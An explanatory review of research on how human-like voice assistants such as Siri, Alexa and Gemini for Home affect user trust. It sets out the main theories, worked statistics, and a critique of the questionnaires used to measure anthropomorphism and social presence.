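# Anthropomorphism in Voice Assistants and User Trust: How Human-Likeness Is Measured and What It Does

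## Voice assistants, human-likeness and trust: the basic ideas

A voice assistant is software that takes spoken requests and answers in speech, on a phone, smart speaker or other device. Apple's Siri, Amazon's Alexa and Google Assistant are the best-known examples. People use them to set timers, play music, check the weather and switch off lights. Many owners talk about them as if they were people. They may call Alexa "she" or say Siri is "being difficult", and some users say please to them. Psychologists call this anthropomorphism, which means attributing human traits, feelings or a mind to something that is not human.

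Researchers in marketing, psychology and human-computer interaction want to know whether anthropomorphizing voice assistants has consequences. If people trust a human-sounding assistant more, they may use it more and act on its answers more readily, which is good or bad depending on how often the answers are right. Some theories predict that human-likeness increases trust, while others predict that it reduces trust.

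### From Siri to assistants built on large language models

Apple put Siri on the iPhone in October 2011. Microsoft's Cortana and Amazon's Alexa followed in 2014 and Google Assistant in 2016; Microsoft discontinued Cortana in 2023. Assistants of that generation worked in much the same way. As Wagner and Schramm-Klein (2019) describe in *Alexa, Are You Human?*, the user speaks an activation word, the software records the command and interprets it with the help of online databases, and it then returns a spoken answer, a recommendation or an action. Staff writers scripted many of the replies, including jokes. This design suits commands, but Desai, Dubiel and Leiva (2024) argue in *Examining Humanness as a Metaphor to Design Voice User Interfaces* that an exchange of single requests and responses falls well short of conversation.

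A large language model is a program that generates text word by word after training on very large collections of writing. An assistant built on one writes a new reply each time, can use what the user said earlier in the conversation, and can respond to follow-up questions on almost any subject. By December 2026, Apple, Amazon and Google had all made such assistants available to users, though none had finished replacing its older assistant.

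Apple (2026) announced Siri AI in June, calling it far more conversational than the old Siri. On recent devices, users can set how expressive the voice is and how fast it talks. Apple began releasing it to the public in September as an English beta, with five more languages due in October. At launch it was not available in China or on iPhones and iPads in the European Union. Google's Gemini models helped train it, according to Engadget's *iOS 27 with Siri AI will be available on September 14* (2026).

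Google began offering Gemini for Home as a replacement for Assistant in autumn 2025, and owners of its speakers can still choose between them. Schenck (2026) reported in *Google Assistant will stop working on smart speakers and displays* that this choice will end on 2 August 2027, when Google retires Assistant on home devices. Gemini for Home is still changing, and Keverenge (2026) reported in *Gemini for Home gets faster responses, smoother chats, and fixes* that a November update made its storytelling more expressive and fixed problems with follow-up commands.

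Amazon's equivalent is Alexa+, which is free with a Prime subscription. Amazon (2026) says that "the new Alexa experiences" have hundreds of millions of users, who talk to Alexa two to three times more. The phrase is loose, and Constantin (2026) reported in *Alexa for Shopping hits 400m users after Amazon blocked Meta's Muse* that Alexa for Shopping, the assistant in Amazon's own store, had more than 400 million users in a year. Amazon's figure is therefore hard to read as a count of people speaking to a device at home.

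This makes older research harder to apply. Most of the founding studies concern assistants from 2016 to 2022, and how the products talk and what they can do have changed since then. A finding about Alexa in 2019 may not hold for Alexa+. Readers can also no longer tell from the product name what a participant heard, since two Siri owners may have set different voices and an overnight update may change how a speaker sounds.

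### Four things that go by the name of anthropomorphism

A social cue is a feature of a voice assistant that resembles human behaviour, such as a warm, natural voice, a name, a sense of humour or the use of "I". Social cues are part of the product, and designers put them there on purpose. Desai and colleagues point out that Google and Amazon both published instructions for giving an assistant a persona, including personality traits and emotional reactions.

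Perceived human-likeness is how human a particular user judges the assistant to be, and researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. A new voice may raise the score a lot for one listener and not at all for another. A claim such as "anthropomorphism increases trust" may come from an experiment in which trust rose after the voice was changed, or from a survey in which people who rated their assistant as more human also reported more trust. A designer can learn little from the survey finding about what a new voice would do.

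People also differ in how readily they see human traits in non-human things, which is called their anthropomorphic tendency. In *Who sees human?*, Waytz, Cacioppo and Epley (2010) treat it as a stable difference between individuals. Someone who names their car, for example, will probably also rate Alexa as rather human. If such people are also more trusting, ratings of human-likeness and trust will be correlated in a survey even though nothing about Alexa caused the correlation. A study that doesn't measure this tendency cannot rule this out.

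A user can say "she's in a mood today" without believing that the machine really has a mind. Wagner and Schramm-Klein distinguish implicit anthropomorphism, which is spontaneous and unconscious, from explicit anthropomorphism, which a person has thought about and can report. Direct questions measure the explicit kind. The interview research that Desai and colleagues review suggests that many users have no settled view. They switch between human descriptions and words like "genie" or "encyclopedia" without seeing a contradiction, and some older adults place an assistant somewhere between a person and an object.

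Brain imaging has not settled whether people literally believe that objects have minds. Chicago Booth's *Are you looking at me* describes work in which thinking about objects engaged the brain regions that people use to infer what others are thinking. The psychologist Nicholas Epley concludes that seeing a mind in a thing "may not be mere metaphor". He may be right, but readers also work out the motives of characters in novels without believing that the characters exist.

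Published definitions of anthropomorphism describe different phenomena. Zlotowski, Proudfoot and colleagues describe it in *Anthropomorphism* (2015) as a tendency to see human-like shapes in the environment. Epley and two co-authors define it in *On seeing human* (2007) as a tendency to attribute human characteristics, motives, intentions or emotions to non-human agents. Others use the word only when people sincerely believe that a non-human agent has such traits. Two papers can therefore agree on the facts and still seem to contradict each other about anthropomorphism.

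### Trust, reliance and engagement

Trust is an attitude, the willingness to depend on the assistant when it could fail or do harm. Much of the research borrows from a 1995 model of trust between people by Roger Mayer, James Davis and David Schoorman. Alipour, Hartmann and Alimardani (2025), in *Would You Rely on an Eerie Agent?*, summarise the model as three beliefs about another's ability, benevolence and integrity. For a smart speaker, ability is whether the alarm will go off on time, benevolence is whether the coffee it recommends suits the buyer or the seller, and integrity might be whether the company keeps its word about recordings. A friendly voice could plausibly make the assistant seem more benevolent without making it seem more able. Other researchers define trust more narrowly, as confidence in what the machine can do, and a study using that definition could miss such an effect.

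Reliance is the behaviour of acting on what the assistant says or letting it do a task. It can occur without trust, as when a cook whose hands are covered in dough uses an assistant she does not much trust. Someone who trusts an assistant completely may also have no reason to use it. Alipour and colleagues cite an experiment by Philipp Kulms and Stefan Kopp in which people reported more trust in a more human-looking adviser, but whether they followed the advice depended on its quality.

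Overreliance is acting on an assistant's answer when that answer is wrong. If an assistant answers 100 questions and gets 90 right, a user who acts on every answer overrelies 10 times. A warier user who rejects 30 answers, 5 of them wrong, overrelies only 5 times but also rejects 25 right answers. Counting how often each user followed the assistant, 100 times against 70, does not show who used it better.

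Engagement is how much, how long and how willingly people use the assistant. Amazon's "two to three times more" is a claim about engagement. Greater trust could explain the increase, but so could novelty or a wider range of things to ask for.

### Why human-likeness might raise trust

The theory that computers are social actors, often shortened to CASA, dates from the 1990s. Nass and Moon (2000) gave the best-known explanation of it in *Machines and Mindlessness*. They argued that people learn social rules so thoroughly that they apply them without thinking. A few cues, such as words on a screen, replies that depend on what the user did, or a familiar role, are enough to make people follow these rules without considering whether the other party is human.

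In the experiments they reviewed, participants applied gender stereotypes to computers. They rated content more highly when it appeared on a television set described as a specialist than on one described as a generalist. They also responded to a computer's "personality", which the experimenters had created only by wording its scripted text as firm assertions or timid suggestions. In the politeness study that Nass and his colleagues often cited, people rated a computer more favorably when that same computer asked for the evaluation than when a different one did.

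Sundar and Nass (2000), in *Source orientation in human-computer interaction*, tested whether people who are polite to a computer are really responding to its programmer. They gave everyone an identical session but told some that they were dealing with a computer and others that they were dealing with its programmers. The two groups responded differently, which favours the view that people respond to the machine, since the label should make no difference if they already have the programmer in mind. However, people do not treat machines entirely as they treat other people. In a text chat with scripted replies, people who believed that a person in the next room was typing did far more to build a relationship than those who believed that they were talking to a program.

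Applying CASA to trust requires a further assumption, that the social rules people carry over to computers include giving a courteous speaker the benefit of the doubt. That is plausible, but the classic experiments used desktop computers and mostly did not measure it. Nass and Moon also deny that anthropomorphism explains their results. They use the term to mean a considered belief that the computer is like a person, and their participants knew it was not. If Nass and Moon are right, a warm voice could affect someone who rates the assistant as a mere machine, and a questionnaire on perceived human-likeness would miss the effect.

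Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo started from a different question, which is why the same person humanises one thing and not another. Their three-factor theory names one cognitive cause and two motives:

- Elicited agent knowledge. People know more about being human than about being anything else, so they reach for that knowledge first. A voice brings it to mind.
- Effectance motivation. People want to predict and control what is around them. Treating a puzzling device as if it had intentions makes its behaviour seem explicable.
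- Sociality motivation. People want company, and those who lack it are readier to find it in things.

The theory predicts that lonely owners will humanise an assistant more than sociable ones, and that people with a strong need for control will do so most when it behaves erratically. It is less direct about trust. One possible link is effectance. A device that seems explicable also seems predictable, and people will depend on what they think they can predict. That impression can be wrong. Deciding that Alexa "misheard because she was distracted" makes the owner feel they understand the error, but doesn't help them guess when the next one will come.

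Social presence is the feeling of being in contact with another person while using a technology. John Short, Ederyn Williams and Bruce Christie introduced the idea in 1976 to compare media that connect people. A telephone call gives a stronger sense of the other person than a letter does, and a meeting gives a stronger sense than a call. Later researchers treated social presence as part of the user's experience rather than a property of the medium, which let them apply it to technologies with no second person involved. Social presence is thought to increase trust because people judge goodwill partly from tone, timing and attentiveness, and an interface that supplies those signals feels more like a person. In many survey models, the assistant's voice therefore affects the user's trust through social presence.

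In their 1956 essay on parasocial interaction, Donald Horton and Richard Wohl observed that radio and television performers who spoke directly to the audience, as if in private conversation, gave listeners the sense of knowing them personally. The acquaintance was one-sided, since the performer controlled it and did not know the listener existed. Part of its appeal was dependability, because the host appeared every evening and was always the same. Later writers distinguish the momentary feeling during a broadcast from the relationship that builds up over months.

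A voice assistant fits this pattern imperfectly. It answers, which no radio host of the 1950s could do, and it may store facts about its owner. But only the owner cares about the relationship, and a company decides how the character behaves. The theory also predicts that trust and engagement grow with repeated, reliable contact, so a single laboratory session would be a poor way to study them.

### Why human-likeness might lower trust

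In 1970 the Japanese roboticist Masahiro Mori proposed that people warm to robots as they become more human-like, but only up to a point. Just short of full likeness, people feel uneasy instead, and the warmth returns only when the robot is nearly indistinguishable from a person. Mori drew this as a curve, and the dip in it is the uncanny valley. One explanation, which Wagner and Schramm-Klein cite, is that people change the standard of comparison. They give a crude robot credit for any human features but mark a nearly human one down for every flaw.

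A smart speaker has no face, but Wagner and Schramm-Klein suggest that an assistant could still fall into the uncanny valley if a very human voice clashed with plainly mechanical behaviour. Whether the valley exists is disputed, partly because a fair test needs several degrees of human-likeness and many studies have too few. Alipour and colleagues reviewed 53 studies that looked at the valley and trust together. Many found that eeriness reduced trust, while others found no effect. Most had shown people still images or imaginary scenarios instead of letting them interact with anything. Mori's curve also describes affinity, which is not the same as trust. For example, a traveller may find a voice creepy and still believe what it says about the trains.

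Disappointed expectation is a simpler mechanism and, for voice assistants, probably the more important one. It depends on the partner model, which is a user's beliefs about how able and how human a dialogue partner is. A fluent human voice suggests human abilities, so the user speaks freely, and when the assistant fails, the failure looks worse than it would have from something that sounded like a machine. Desai and colleagues link the label "assistant" to high expectations before use and, when the product does not meet them, to occasional use or none. They also describe an experiment in which Pranav Khadpe and colleagues introduced chatbots to people as, for instance, a "toddler" or a "shrewd executive". Descriptions that suggested competence attracted more new users, but people rated the bot better afterwards and were more willing to keep using it when the description suggested little competence.

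A listener can find a voice eerie within seconds but needs some experience of failure to feel disappointed, so short experiments are likely to miss disappointment. Better technology should also affect the two reactions differently. An assistant built on a large language model can do more of what its voice leads users to expect, which should reduce disappointment but not eeriness. Its remaining errors may be harder to spot, though, because a fluent wrong answer sounds just like a right one, and users who don't notice an error will go on trusting the assistant.

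### Five statistics

Studies in this field report most of their results in a handful of statistics. The numbers below are invented.

A correlation measures how closely two sets of scores move together, on a scale from −1 to 1. If five users score an assistant's human-likeness 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and their trust in it 2, 1, 4, 3 and 5, the correlation is 0.80.

A structural equation model is a statistical model that estimates several links between questionnaire scores at once. A path coefficient is the estimated strength of one of those links, holding the other modelled links constant. Suppose human-likeness correlates 0.50 with trust, usefulness correlates 0.60 with trust, and human-likeness and usefulness correlate 0.50 with each other. With both in the model, the path coefficient from human-likeness to trust is only 0.27. This means that among users who find the assistant equally useful,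 those one standard deviation higher on human-likeness are about a quarter of a standard deviation higher on trust. (A standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around their average.) The researcher assumes the direction of the link, and the same data would fit a model in which trust makes the assistant seem more human.

Cronbach's alpha measures how consistent people's answers are across the questions in a scale. For k questions with an average correlation of r between them, the standardised version is kr / (1 + (k − 1)r). Four questions with an average correlation of 0.50 give an alpha of 0.80, and researchers commonly accept anything above 0.70. But ten questions with an average correlation of only 0.30 give 0.81, so a long scale can have a high alpha even if its questions are only loosely related.

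Average variance extracted is the average of the squared loadings, where a loading is the correlation between a question and the trait it is meant to measure. Loadings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 give 0.65, which means that the trait accounts for 65% of the variation in the answers. The usual minimum is 50%. The square root, here 0.80, should also be larger than the trait's correlation with any other trait in the model. If human-likeness in this example correlated 0.85 with social presence, researchers could not conclude from the questionnaire that the two are different things.

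To compare groups in experiments, researchers use the standardised mean difference, which is the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation. If people who hear a natural voice average 5.2 for trust, people who hear a robotic one average 4.8, and the standard deviation is 1.0, the standardised difference is 0.4. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. If scores are normally distributed, a difference of 0.4 means that about 66% of people who heard the natural voice trust the assistant more than the average person who heard the robotic one. With no difference between the groups, the figure would be 50%.

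## The questionnaires that measure perceived human-likeness

Researchers usually measure how human an assistant seems by asking users to rate a list of statements or word pairs, then averaging the answers into a score. The many questionnaires of this kind do not all measure the same thing, so a user may count as seeing Alexa as human-like on one but not on another. A survey's findings about human-likeness and trust therefore depend partly on which questionnaire the researcher chose.

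### A scale borrowed from robotics

The best-known list comes from the study of robots. Christoph Bartneck and three co-authors published the Godspeed questionnaire in 2009 to record people's impressions of robots, and one of its five parts covers anthropomorphism. The HRI Scale Database's *Godspeed scale* (2024), an entry in a catalogue of questionnaires on human-robot interaction, gives the word pairs in that part:

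- fake / natural
- machinelike / humanlike
- unconscious / conscious
- artificial / lifelike
- moving rigidly / moving elegantly

For each of five word pairs, respondents mark a position from 1 to 5 between the two words, a format psychologists call a semantic differential. The score is the average of the five marks. Moussawi and Koufaris (2019), in *Perceived Intelligence and Perceived Anthropomorphism of Personal Intelligent Agents*, trace the pairs to an earlier questionnaire by Aaron Powers and Sara Kiesler, who were studying a robot that gave advice.

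Bartneck (2023), in *Godspeed Questionnaire Series*, counts translations of the questionnaire into 19 languages and ranks it among the most cited in its field. Despite this popularity, Godspeed scores only 23% on the catalogue's checklist of good practice for questionnaires. Its developers did not report testing its validity, that is, whether a score reflects the trait it is supposed to measure.

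The last pair is about movement, so it doesn't apply to a smart speaker. A researcher may drop it, leaving four pairs, or change "moving" to "speaking", which makes it a new question, and in either case may still report a Godspeed score. The other pairs combine how the device sounds with whether it seems to have a mind. A user who finds the voice perfectly natural but is sure that the speaker is not conscious could mark 5 for one pair and 1 for the other, which gives the same average, 3, as a user with no opinion who marks the midpoint for both.

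### Two kinds of human trait

The psychologist Nick Haslam developed his account of humanness by studying how people deny it to others. He distinguishes two sets of traits. Uniquely human traits set people apart from animals, and Moussawi and Koufaris give "polite", "analytical" and "talkative" as examples. Human nature traits, such as being curious, friendly, emotional or passionate, are typical of people even if some animals share them. People liken someone to an animal when they deny them uniquely human traits, and to a machine when they deny them human nature traits.

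This distinction is useful for voice assistants. Alexa is polite and talkative, unlike a dog, but lacks a dog's affection. If Haslam is right, an assistant should score high on uniquely human traits and low on human nature traits, and averaging the two scores would hide the difference.

Peter Ruijten and colleagues used Haslam's traits for a list of 25 items about robots. They scored it with a Rasch model, which orders items by how hard they are to agree with. Most people might accept that a robot can understand language, fewer that it can be ambitious, and hardly any that it can feel love. A higher score means that a person accepts more of the items that are hard to agree with. The method can also help identify careless answers, since someone who says a robot can feel love but not understand language is probably not reading the questions. The HRI Scale Database's *Anthropomorphism Rasch*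 (2024) credits the developers for testing the structure and reliability of a scale of this kind, but notes that they did not list the final items. This omission makes the scale hard for others to use.

### From 15 statements to six

Moussawi and Koufaris wanted a scale for software without a body. They began with 15 statements taken from earlier questionnaires about robots and a self-driving car. The statements referred to "the personal intelligent agent", their term for products like Siri and Alexa.

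They tried the statements on about 262 users in interviews, then asked two experienced users and four experts to comment. They reworded some statements and removed others, leaving 14. The statements they changed or cut included "is compassionate" and "is capable of showing love".

Three judges then sorted the 14 statements by how well each matched the definition of anthropomorphism. All three thought an assistant could seem human without showing intelligence, so the researchers removed four statements about being smart, sensing what is happening nearby, anticipating the user's needs and pursuing tasks unprompted. That should leave ten statements, but the paper reports nine.

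In a pilot survey, 249 students who had used an assistant at least twice in the past month rated the nine statements. The researchers looked for statements whose ratings rose and fell together and dropped three that did not fit: that the assistant can feel love, get upset and get frustrated. Users rate the remaining six from 1 to 7. The loadings below come from the pilot, and the last column follows the researchers' reading of Haslam.

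| The assistant… | Loading | Type of trait |
|---|---|---|
| is able to speak like a human | 0.54 | uniquely human |
| can be happy | 0.79 | human nature |
| can be friendly | 0.81 | human nature |
| can be respectful | 0.66 | uniquely human |
| can be funny | 0.67 | uniquely human |
| can be caring | 0.79 | human nature |

All three human nature statements have higher loadings than any of the three uniquely human ones, so the six statements mostly have warmth in common.

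The statement about speech is the weakest, with a loading of 0.54 on anthropomorphism and 0.50 on perceived intelligence, which the researchers measured with a separate scale. A student who agreed that Siri speaks like a human may have meant that it sounds like a person or that it does its tasks well. The researchers removed other statements with this problem but kept this one because they considered it essential to the theory. Based on the published loadings, removing it would have raised the average variance extracted from 0.51 to about 0.56.

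They then gave the scale to 232 new students. Cronbach's alpha was 0.78, which is acceptable. The text of the paper gives the square root of the average variance extracted as above the minimum of 0.70 for every scale in the study, but the results table shows 0.68 for perceived anthropomorphism. Squaring that gives 0.46, so the trait accounts for slightly less than half of the variation in the answers. The scale narrowly misses the minimum but comfortably passes a more important test. Its highest correlation with any other scale was 0.38, with satisfaction, so students were not simply giving the same answer to everything.

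The sample is a bigger limitation, because the participants were undergraduates at one university in the northeastern United States. Of the 232, 78% used Siri and only 2%, about five people, used an Amazon Echo. Researchers who apply the scale to smart speakers are therefore relying on a test that included very few smart speaker users. Siri users mostly hold a phone with a screen, while Echo owners talk to a device across the room, often with other people listening.

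The choice of statements also affects what the scale can show about trust. The self-driving car questionnaire that supplied the four discarded statements measured human-likeness by how smart the car was and how well it could sense, anticipate and plan. Rating a car highly on these abilities is almost the same as saying it drives well, so the ratings are almost certain to correlate with trust. Moussawi and Koufaris avoid this problem, but every trait left on their list is pleasant, so a person who simply likes Siri can agree with all six. Liking the product could then raise both the human-likeness score and the trust score.

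The phrase "can be" also makes some answers hard to interpret. Amazon's writers gave Alexa jokes to tell, so a user may agree that Alexa can be funny as a fact about the product, without seeing it as humanlike. Moussawi and Koufaris expected the scale to remain usable as assistants improve, because none of the statements mentions a particular device or design. But almost everyone may now agree that an assistant built on a large language model speaks like a human, in which case that statement will no longer distinguish one user from another.

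### Social presence items

Many surveys measure social presence instead of, or as well as, human-likeness. The usual items come from David Gefen and Detmar Straub, who wrote them for research on e-mail and online shops. In the version for shops, customers rate how much they sense human contact, personalness, sociability, human warmth and human sensitivity in a website. Researchers studying voice assistants change the items to refer to the assistant instead of the website. Respondents normally use a seven-point scale, and the score is again the average of their ratings.

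These items measure how the encounter feels. An online shop with friendly text and photographs of staff may feel warmer than a bare list of prices, even though nobody supposes that the shop is happy or caring. Similarly, a person living alone might feel that Alexa is company without believing that it has any human traits. A user might also feel no more contact with an assistant than with a ticket machine, yet still consider it courteous and witty.

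### One user, two scores

Suppose a user finds Alexa polite but unfeeling. She rates it from 1 to 7 on Moussawi and Koufaris's six statements and on four social presence items.

| Six-statement scale | Answer | Social presence | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| speaks like a human | 6 | human contact | 2 |
| can be happy | 1 | human warmth | 1 |
| can be friendly | 6 | sociability | 4 |
| can be respectful | 6 | human sensitivity | 1 |
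| can be funny | 5 | | |
| can be caring | 2 | | |
| **Mean** | **4.3** | **Mean** | **2.0** |

She scores slightly above 4, the middle of the seven-point scale, on the six statements, so a researcher would count her as someone who finds Alexa moderately human-like. She scores near the bottom on social presence. The two scores don't contradict each other because she answered different questions for each.

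Suppose she also trusts Alexa a good deal. Her answers would be evidence that human-likeness and trust go together if the survey used the six statements, but evidence against it if the survey used the social presence items.

Her average of 4.3 also describes her own answers poorly. Her three answers about uniquely human traits average 5.7, and her three about human nature average 3.0. Another user who felt lukewarm about everything could answer 4, 4, 5, 4, 4, 5 and get the same 4.3. A researcher who reports only the average cannot tell these two people apart, although they might react very differently to an assistant that suddenly expressed sympathy.

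### Word pairs from people who had just talked to Siri and Alexa

The Partner Modelling Questionnaire is the only one of these instruments developed from the start for speech interfaces. It covers beliefs about the system's ability as well as its human-likeness.

Doyle, Clark and Cowan (2021), in *What Do We See in Them?*, began by having 21 participants put the same nine questions to Siri on a phone, Alexa on an Echo Dot and a member of the research team. The questions ranged from "How are you today?" to requests for directions and opinions about a celebrity. Participants then described in their own words how the three differed and gave an opposite for each word. They produced 246 different pairs, including "spontaneous / pre-programmed", "to help / to serve" and "no agenda / agenda". The researchers added 155 pairs from existing questionnaires, cut the pool to 51 and had people rate the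 speech interface they used most on these. Answers from 356 users fell into three groups, and 23 pairs remained.

In *The Partner Modelling Questionnaire*, Doyle, Gessinger and colleagues (2023) tested those 23 pairs on 117 people from the earlier study and found that the three groups of pairs did not fit the new answers well enough. They removed five pairs, which left 18. Users rate each pair on a seven-point scale. Researchers reverse the scores for some pairs so that they all run in the same direction, then average the scores within each group.

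- Competence and dependability has nine pairs: competent / incompetent, dependable / unreliable, capable / incapable, consistent / inconsistent, reliable / uncertain, expert / amateur, efficient / inefficient, precise / vague and cooperative / uncooperative.
- Human-likeness has six: human-like / machine-like, life-like / tool-like, warm / cold, empathetic / apathetic, personal / generic and social / transactional.
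- Communicative flexibility has three: flexible / inflexible, interpretive / literal and spontaneous / predetermined.

The main advantage of this design is that it gives separate scores, so a researcher can see whether a new voice made an assistant seem warmer, more capable or both. The human-likeness pairs emphasize feeling, so the polite but unfeeling Alexa in the worked example would probably score low on them, closer to her social presence score than to her 4.3.

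Two of the pairs that Doyle and colleagues dropped would have been useful in research on trust. "Honest / misleading" did not fit clearly into any one group, and "authentic / fake" weakened the human-likeness group. Dropping them was statistically reasonable, but it left the questionnaire with nothing on honesty. The questionnaire does contain "dependable" and "reliable", which are close to what many trust questionnaires measure, so a correlation between its competence score and trust would not be surprising.

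The researchers tested the 18 pairs on 232 new people. The fit was better than with 23 pairs, but two of the usual indices narrowly missed their conventional cutoffs. One was 0.89 (the cutoff is above 0.90) and the other was 0.09 (the cutoff is below 0.08). Cronbach's alpha was 0.88 for competence and 0.73 for human-likeness, but only 0.47 for flexibility, which is poor even for a group of three pairs.

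Scores for human-likeness were fairly stable. Among 106 people who filled in the questionnaire three times, the correlation was 0.69 between the first two sets of scores, collected 12 weeks apart, and 0.80 between the last two, collected 4 weeks apart. Researchers can therefore use the questionnaire to follow users over several months. If a company replaces the assistant's software during a study, the correlation may be lower because users noticed the change.

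The HRI Scale Database's *Partner Modeling Questionnaire (PMQ)* rates the questionnaire at 69%, three times the figure for Godspeed. The questionnaire lost points because its developers did not list the final items, but the current version of their paper includes all 18, so the rating should now be somewhat higher.

### The questionnaire in Japanese and German

Most of these scales were first written in English, and translating them tests whether the ideas behind them hold in other languages. In *Cross-Cultural Validation of Partner Models for Voice User Interfaces*, Seaborn, Gessinger and colleagues (2024) translated the 18 pairs into German and Japanese and collected answers from 185 German and 198 Japanese speakers who had used voice assistants.

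The Japanese translators had difficulty with "dependable / unreliable" and "reliable / uncertain". In the English questionnaire, the first pair is about reliance and the second is about trust, but the Japanese words for these ideas overlap so much that people often use them interchangeably. The first seven people to try the translation struggled with the two pairs. The team then built lists of synonyms with native speakers and chose new opposites, and a second group of six could tell the revised pairs apart.

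Overall, the three groups of pairs fitted the German and Japanese answers about as well as the English ones. Cronbach's alpha for human-likeness was 0.83 in German and 0.70 in Japanese, but for flexibility it was only 0.25 in Japanese. The pair "spontaneous / predetermined" had a loading of only 0.15, so it was barely related to its intended group.

Seaborn and colleagues suggest that flexibility may matter less in how Japanese users think about voice assistants. Culture is one possible explanation, but the samples also differed in age and preferred assistant. About 61% of the Japanese participants were 45 or older, while 72% of the Germans were under 35. Most of the Japanese participants preferred Google Assistant, while the Germans were split fairly evenly between Google Assistant, Siri and Alexa. The three word pairs that measure flexibility were also weak as a group in English and German,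 so the pairs themselves are probably part of the problem. The researchers recommend keeping all 18 pairs for now and treating the flexibility score with caution. They expect flexibility to become more important as generative AI gives assistants more varied replies.

### A questionnaire for every kind of artificial agent

*The Artificial Social Agent Questionnaire (ASAQ)* (Fitrianie, Bruijnes and colleagues, 2025) presents the most ambitious of the newer instruments, which covers robots, chatbots, animated characters and voice assistants. More than 100 researchers helped develop it, starting from 189 differently named concepts measured in papers at one leading conference on virtual agents between 2013 and 2018. Experts sorted these into 19 broader concepts, such as believability, likeability, trust and social presence. They also wrote 431 statements, which several rounds of testing reduced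 to 90.

Users rate each statement from −3 (disagree) to 3 (agree), with the product's name in place of "[the agent]". Five statements measure human-like behaviour, including "[The agent] behaves like a real person" and "A human would behave like [the agent]". Others measure human-like appearance, natural behaviour, personality and whether the agent has emotions. A short version has 24 statements, one for each score.

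For the social presence statements, users rate whether the agent "has a social presence", whether it "is a social entity" and whether they have the same social presence as the agent. These are researchers' terms, and ordinary users may not know what they mean. The statements are about what sort of thing the agent is, while Gefen and Straub's items are about a feeling of warmth and contact. Two studies using these different scales could therefore both report results for "social presence" but measure largely different things.

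To test the questionnaire, the team showed 1,066 people a 30-second video of someone interacting with one of 29 agents. The agents included fictional characters and, for contrast, a zombie and two real animals. Cronbach's alpha was 0.84 for human-like behaviour and 0.86 for having emotions, but 0.67 for social presence. The average ratings of four voices and a dog follow, on a scale from −3 to 3.

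| | Human-like behaviour | Social presence | Has emotions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alexa | −0.34 | −0.77 | −1.71 |
| Siri | −0.28 | −0.99 | −1.91 |
| HAL 9000 (*2001: A Space Odyssey*) | 0.23 | −0.26 | −1.06 |
| Samantha (*Her*) | 1.58 | 0.10 | −0.06 |
| A pet dog | −0.62 | 0.48 | 1.10 |

The ratings support Haslam's distinction. Viewers thought Alexa behaved slightly more like a human than the dog did, but they said the dog had emotions and Alexa did not. Researchers should say which aspect of human-likeness they measured, since the dog comes last in one column and first in the other two.

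Published ratings of this kind make a new score easier to interpret. An agent that scores −0.3 for human-like behaviour, for example, is rated about as human-like as Siri and lower than roughly three quarters of the agents in the set.

Fitrianie and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings have limits. The viewers watched half a minute of someone else's conversation on video, which is not much like living with a smart speaker. Their memories of the films may also have affected their ratings. The reference set dates from 2021 and 2022, before assistants built on large language models were in common use.

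The team also recommends reporting the sum of all 24 scores, but this total makes little sense for voice assistants. Alexa loses 2.47 points because it does not look like a human. A real fish has the highest total, 32, compared with 10 for Alexa and 13 for Siri. The separate scores are therefore more useful than the total for studying human-likeness.

### Measuring the person instead of the assistant

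The Individual Differences in Anthropomorphism Questionnaire (IDAQ), published by Waytz and his co-authors in 2010, measures a person's tendency to anthropomorphize. Respondents answer 30 questions about animals, natural things and technology on an 11-point scale. Only 15 of the questions count towards the score. These are about minds and feelings, for example "To what extent does the ocean have consciousness?" The other 15 are about ordinary properties and disguise the questionnaire's purpose.

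None of the IDAQ's questions are about the respondent's own assistant, so it cannot show whether a new voice made Alexa seem more human. But researchers can use it to check whether perceived human-likeness and trust are still correlated among people who are equally prone to anthropomorphize.

Doyle and colleagues gave both questionnaires to 116 people. They expected people with a stronger general tendency to anthropomorphize to rate their assistant as more human-like, but found no statistically significant correlation. (The paper's introduction lists the lack of a correlation as a predicted result, but the hypotheses section lists a positive correlation.) If the finding holds, this tendency distorts surveys of human-likeness and trust less than one might fear. However, with 116 people a correlation has to reach about 0.18 to be statistically significant, so the study could easily have missed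 a weak one. Believing that the ocean has a mind may also differ from finding a voice assistant human-like, since the assistant was designed to seem so.

### How people speak to the device

Researchers can also listen to what users say instead of using questionnaires. This could detect implicit anthropomorphism that people do not report, and it does not require anyone to interpret the term "social entity".

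The studies that Doyle, Clark and Cowan reviewed found that people use simpler sentences when talking to machines than when talking to other people, and fewer pronouns that refer back to something already mentioned. They also copy a computer's words more than a person's, and a basic computer's more than an advanced one's. For example, someone who normally says "couch" may switch to "sofa" after the computer says it. The usual explanation is that people copy words to help a partner they think is limited. If so, more copying suggests a lower opinion of the partner's ability.

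Social cues also affect how people speak. People used more American words with a system that had an American accent than with one that had an Irish accent. When a system's conversational style was more human, people became more polite, made requests less directly and said "you" more often.

These signs are hard to interpret on their own. People may say please to Alexa out of habit or to set an example for their children, and they may call it "she" only because the product has a woman's name. Pronouns are even less useful across languages, since German speakers have to choose them by grammatical gender and Japanese speakers often leave them out. Doyle and colleagues also note that the results on word copying are inconsistent, and that some very similar experiments found no effect of what people believed about their partner. They developed their questionnaire partly for this reason. Speech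 is probably most useful as a check on questionnaire answers, especially when the two disagree.

### One scale or many

Most researchers write their own questions. Doyle and colleagues cite a review by Leigh Clark and others that covered 68 studies of speech interfaces. Forty of the studies used questionnaires to measure users' attitudes, and 38 of those used custom-made ones. Many measured a whole concept with a single question.

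Measurement is nearly as inconsistent in related fields. *A Scoping Review of HRI Research on 'Anthropomorphism'* (Damholdt, Quick and colleagues, 2023) examined 57 robot studies with 2,947 participants and found seven definitions of anthropomorphism. Researchers had altered an existing questionnaire in 26 of the studies and written their own in 17. The new questions covered nine themes, from personality to shared intentions. In 81 studies of virtual agents, Fitrianie and colleagues counted 89 questionnaires, 76% of which appeared in only one paper.

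A common scale makes results comparable. If one study finds that human-likeness raises trust and another finds that it doesn't, readers need to know whether the assistants differed or only the questions did. Researchers who combine many studies in a meta-analysis have the same problem with every study they include. Testing a questionnaire properly also takes several samples and hundreds of people, which few teams can recruit for a single experiment.

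Fitrianie and colleagues also argue that a replication should reproduce the user's experience, not the agent, and that a standard questionnaire would show whether it had. This argument applies especially well to voice assistants. No one can repeat an experiment with the Alexa of 2019, because the product has changed. The argument assumes that the experience people report produces the effect, which Nass and Moon would dispute.

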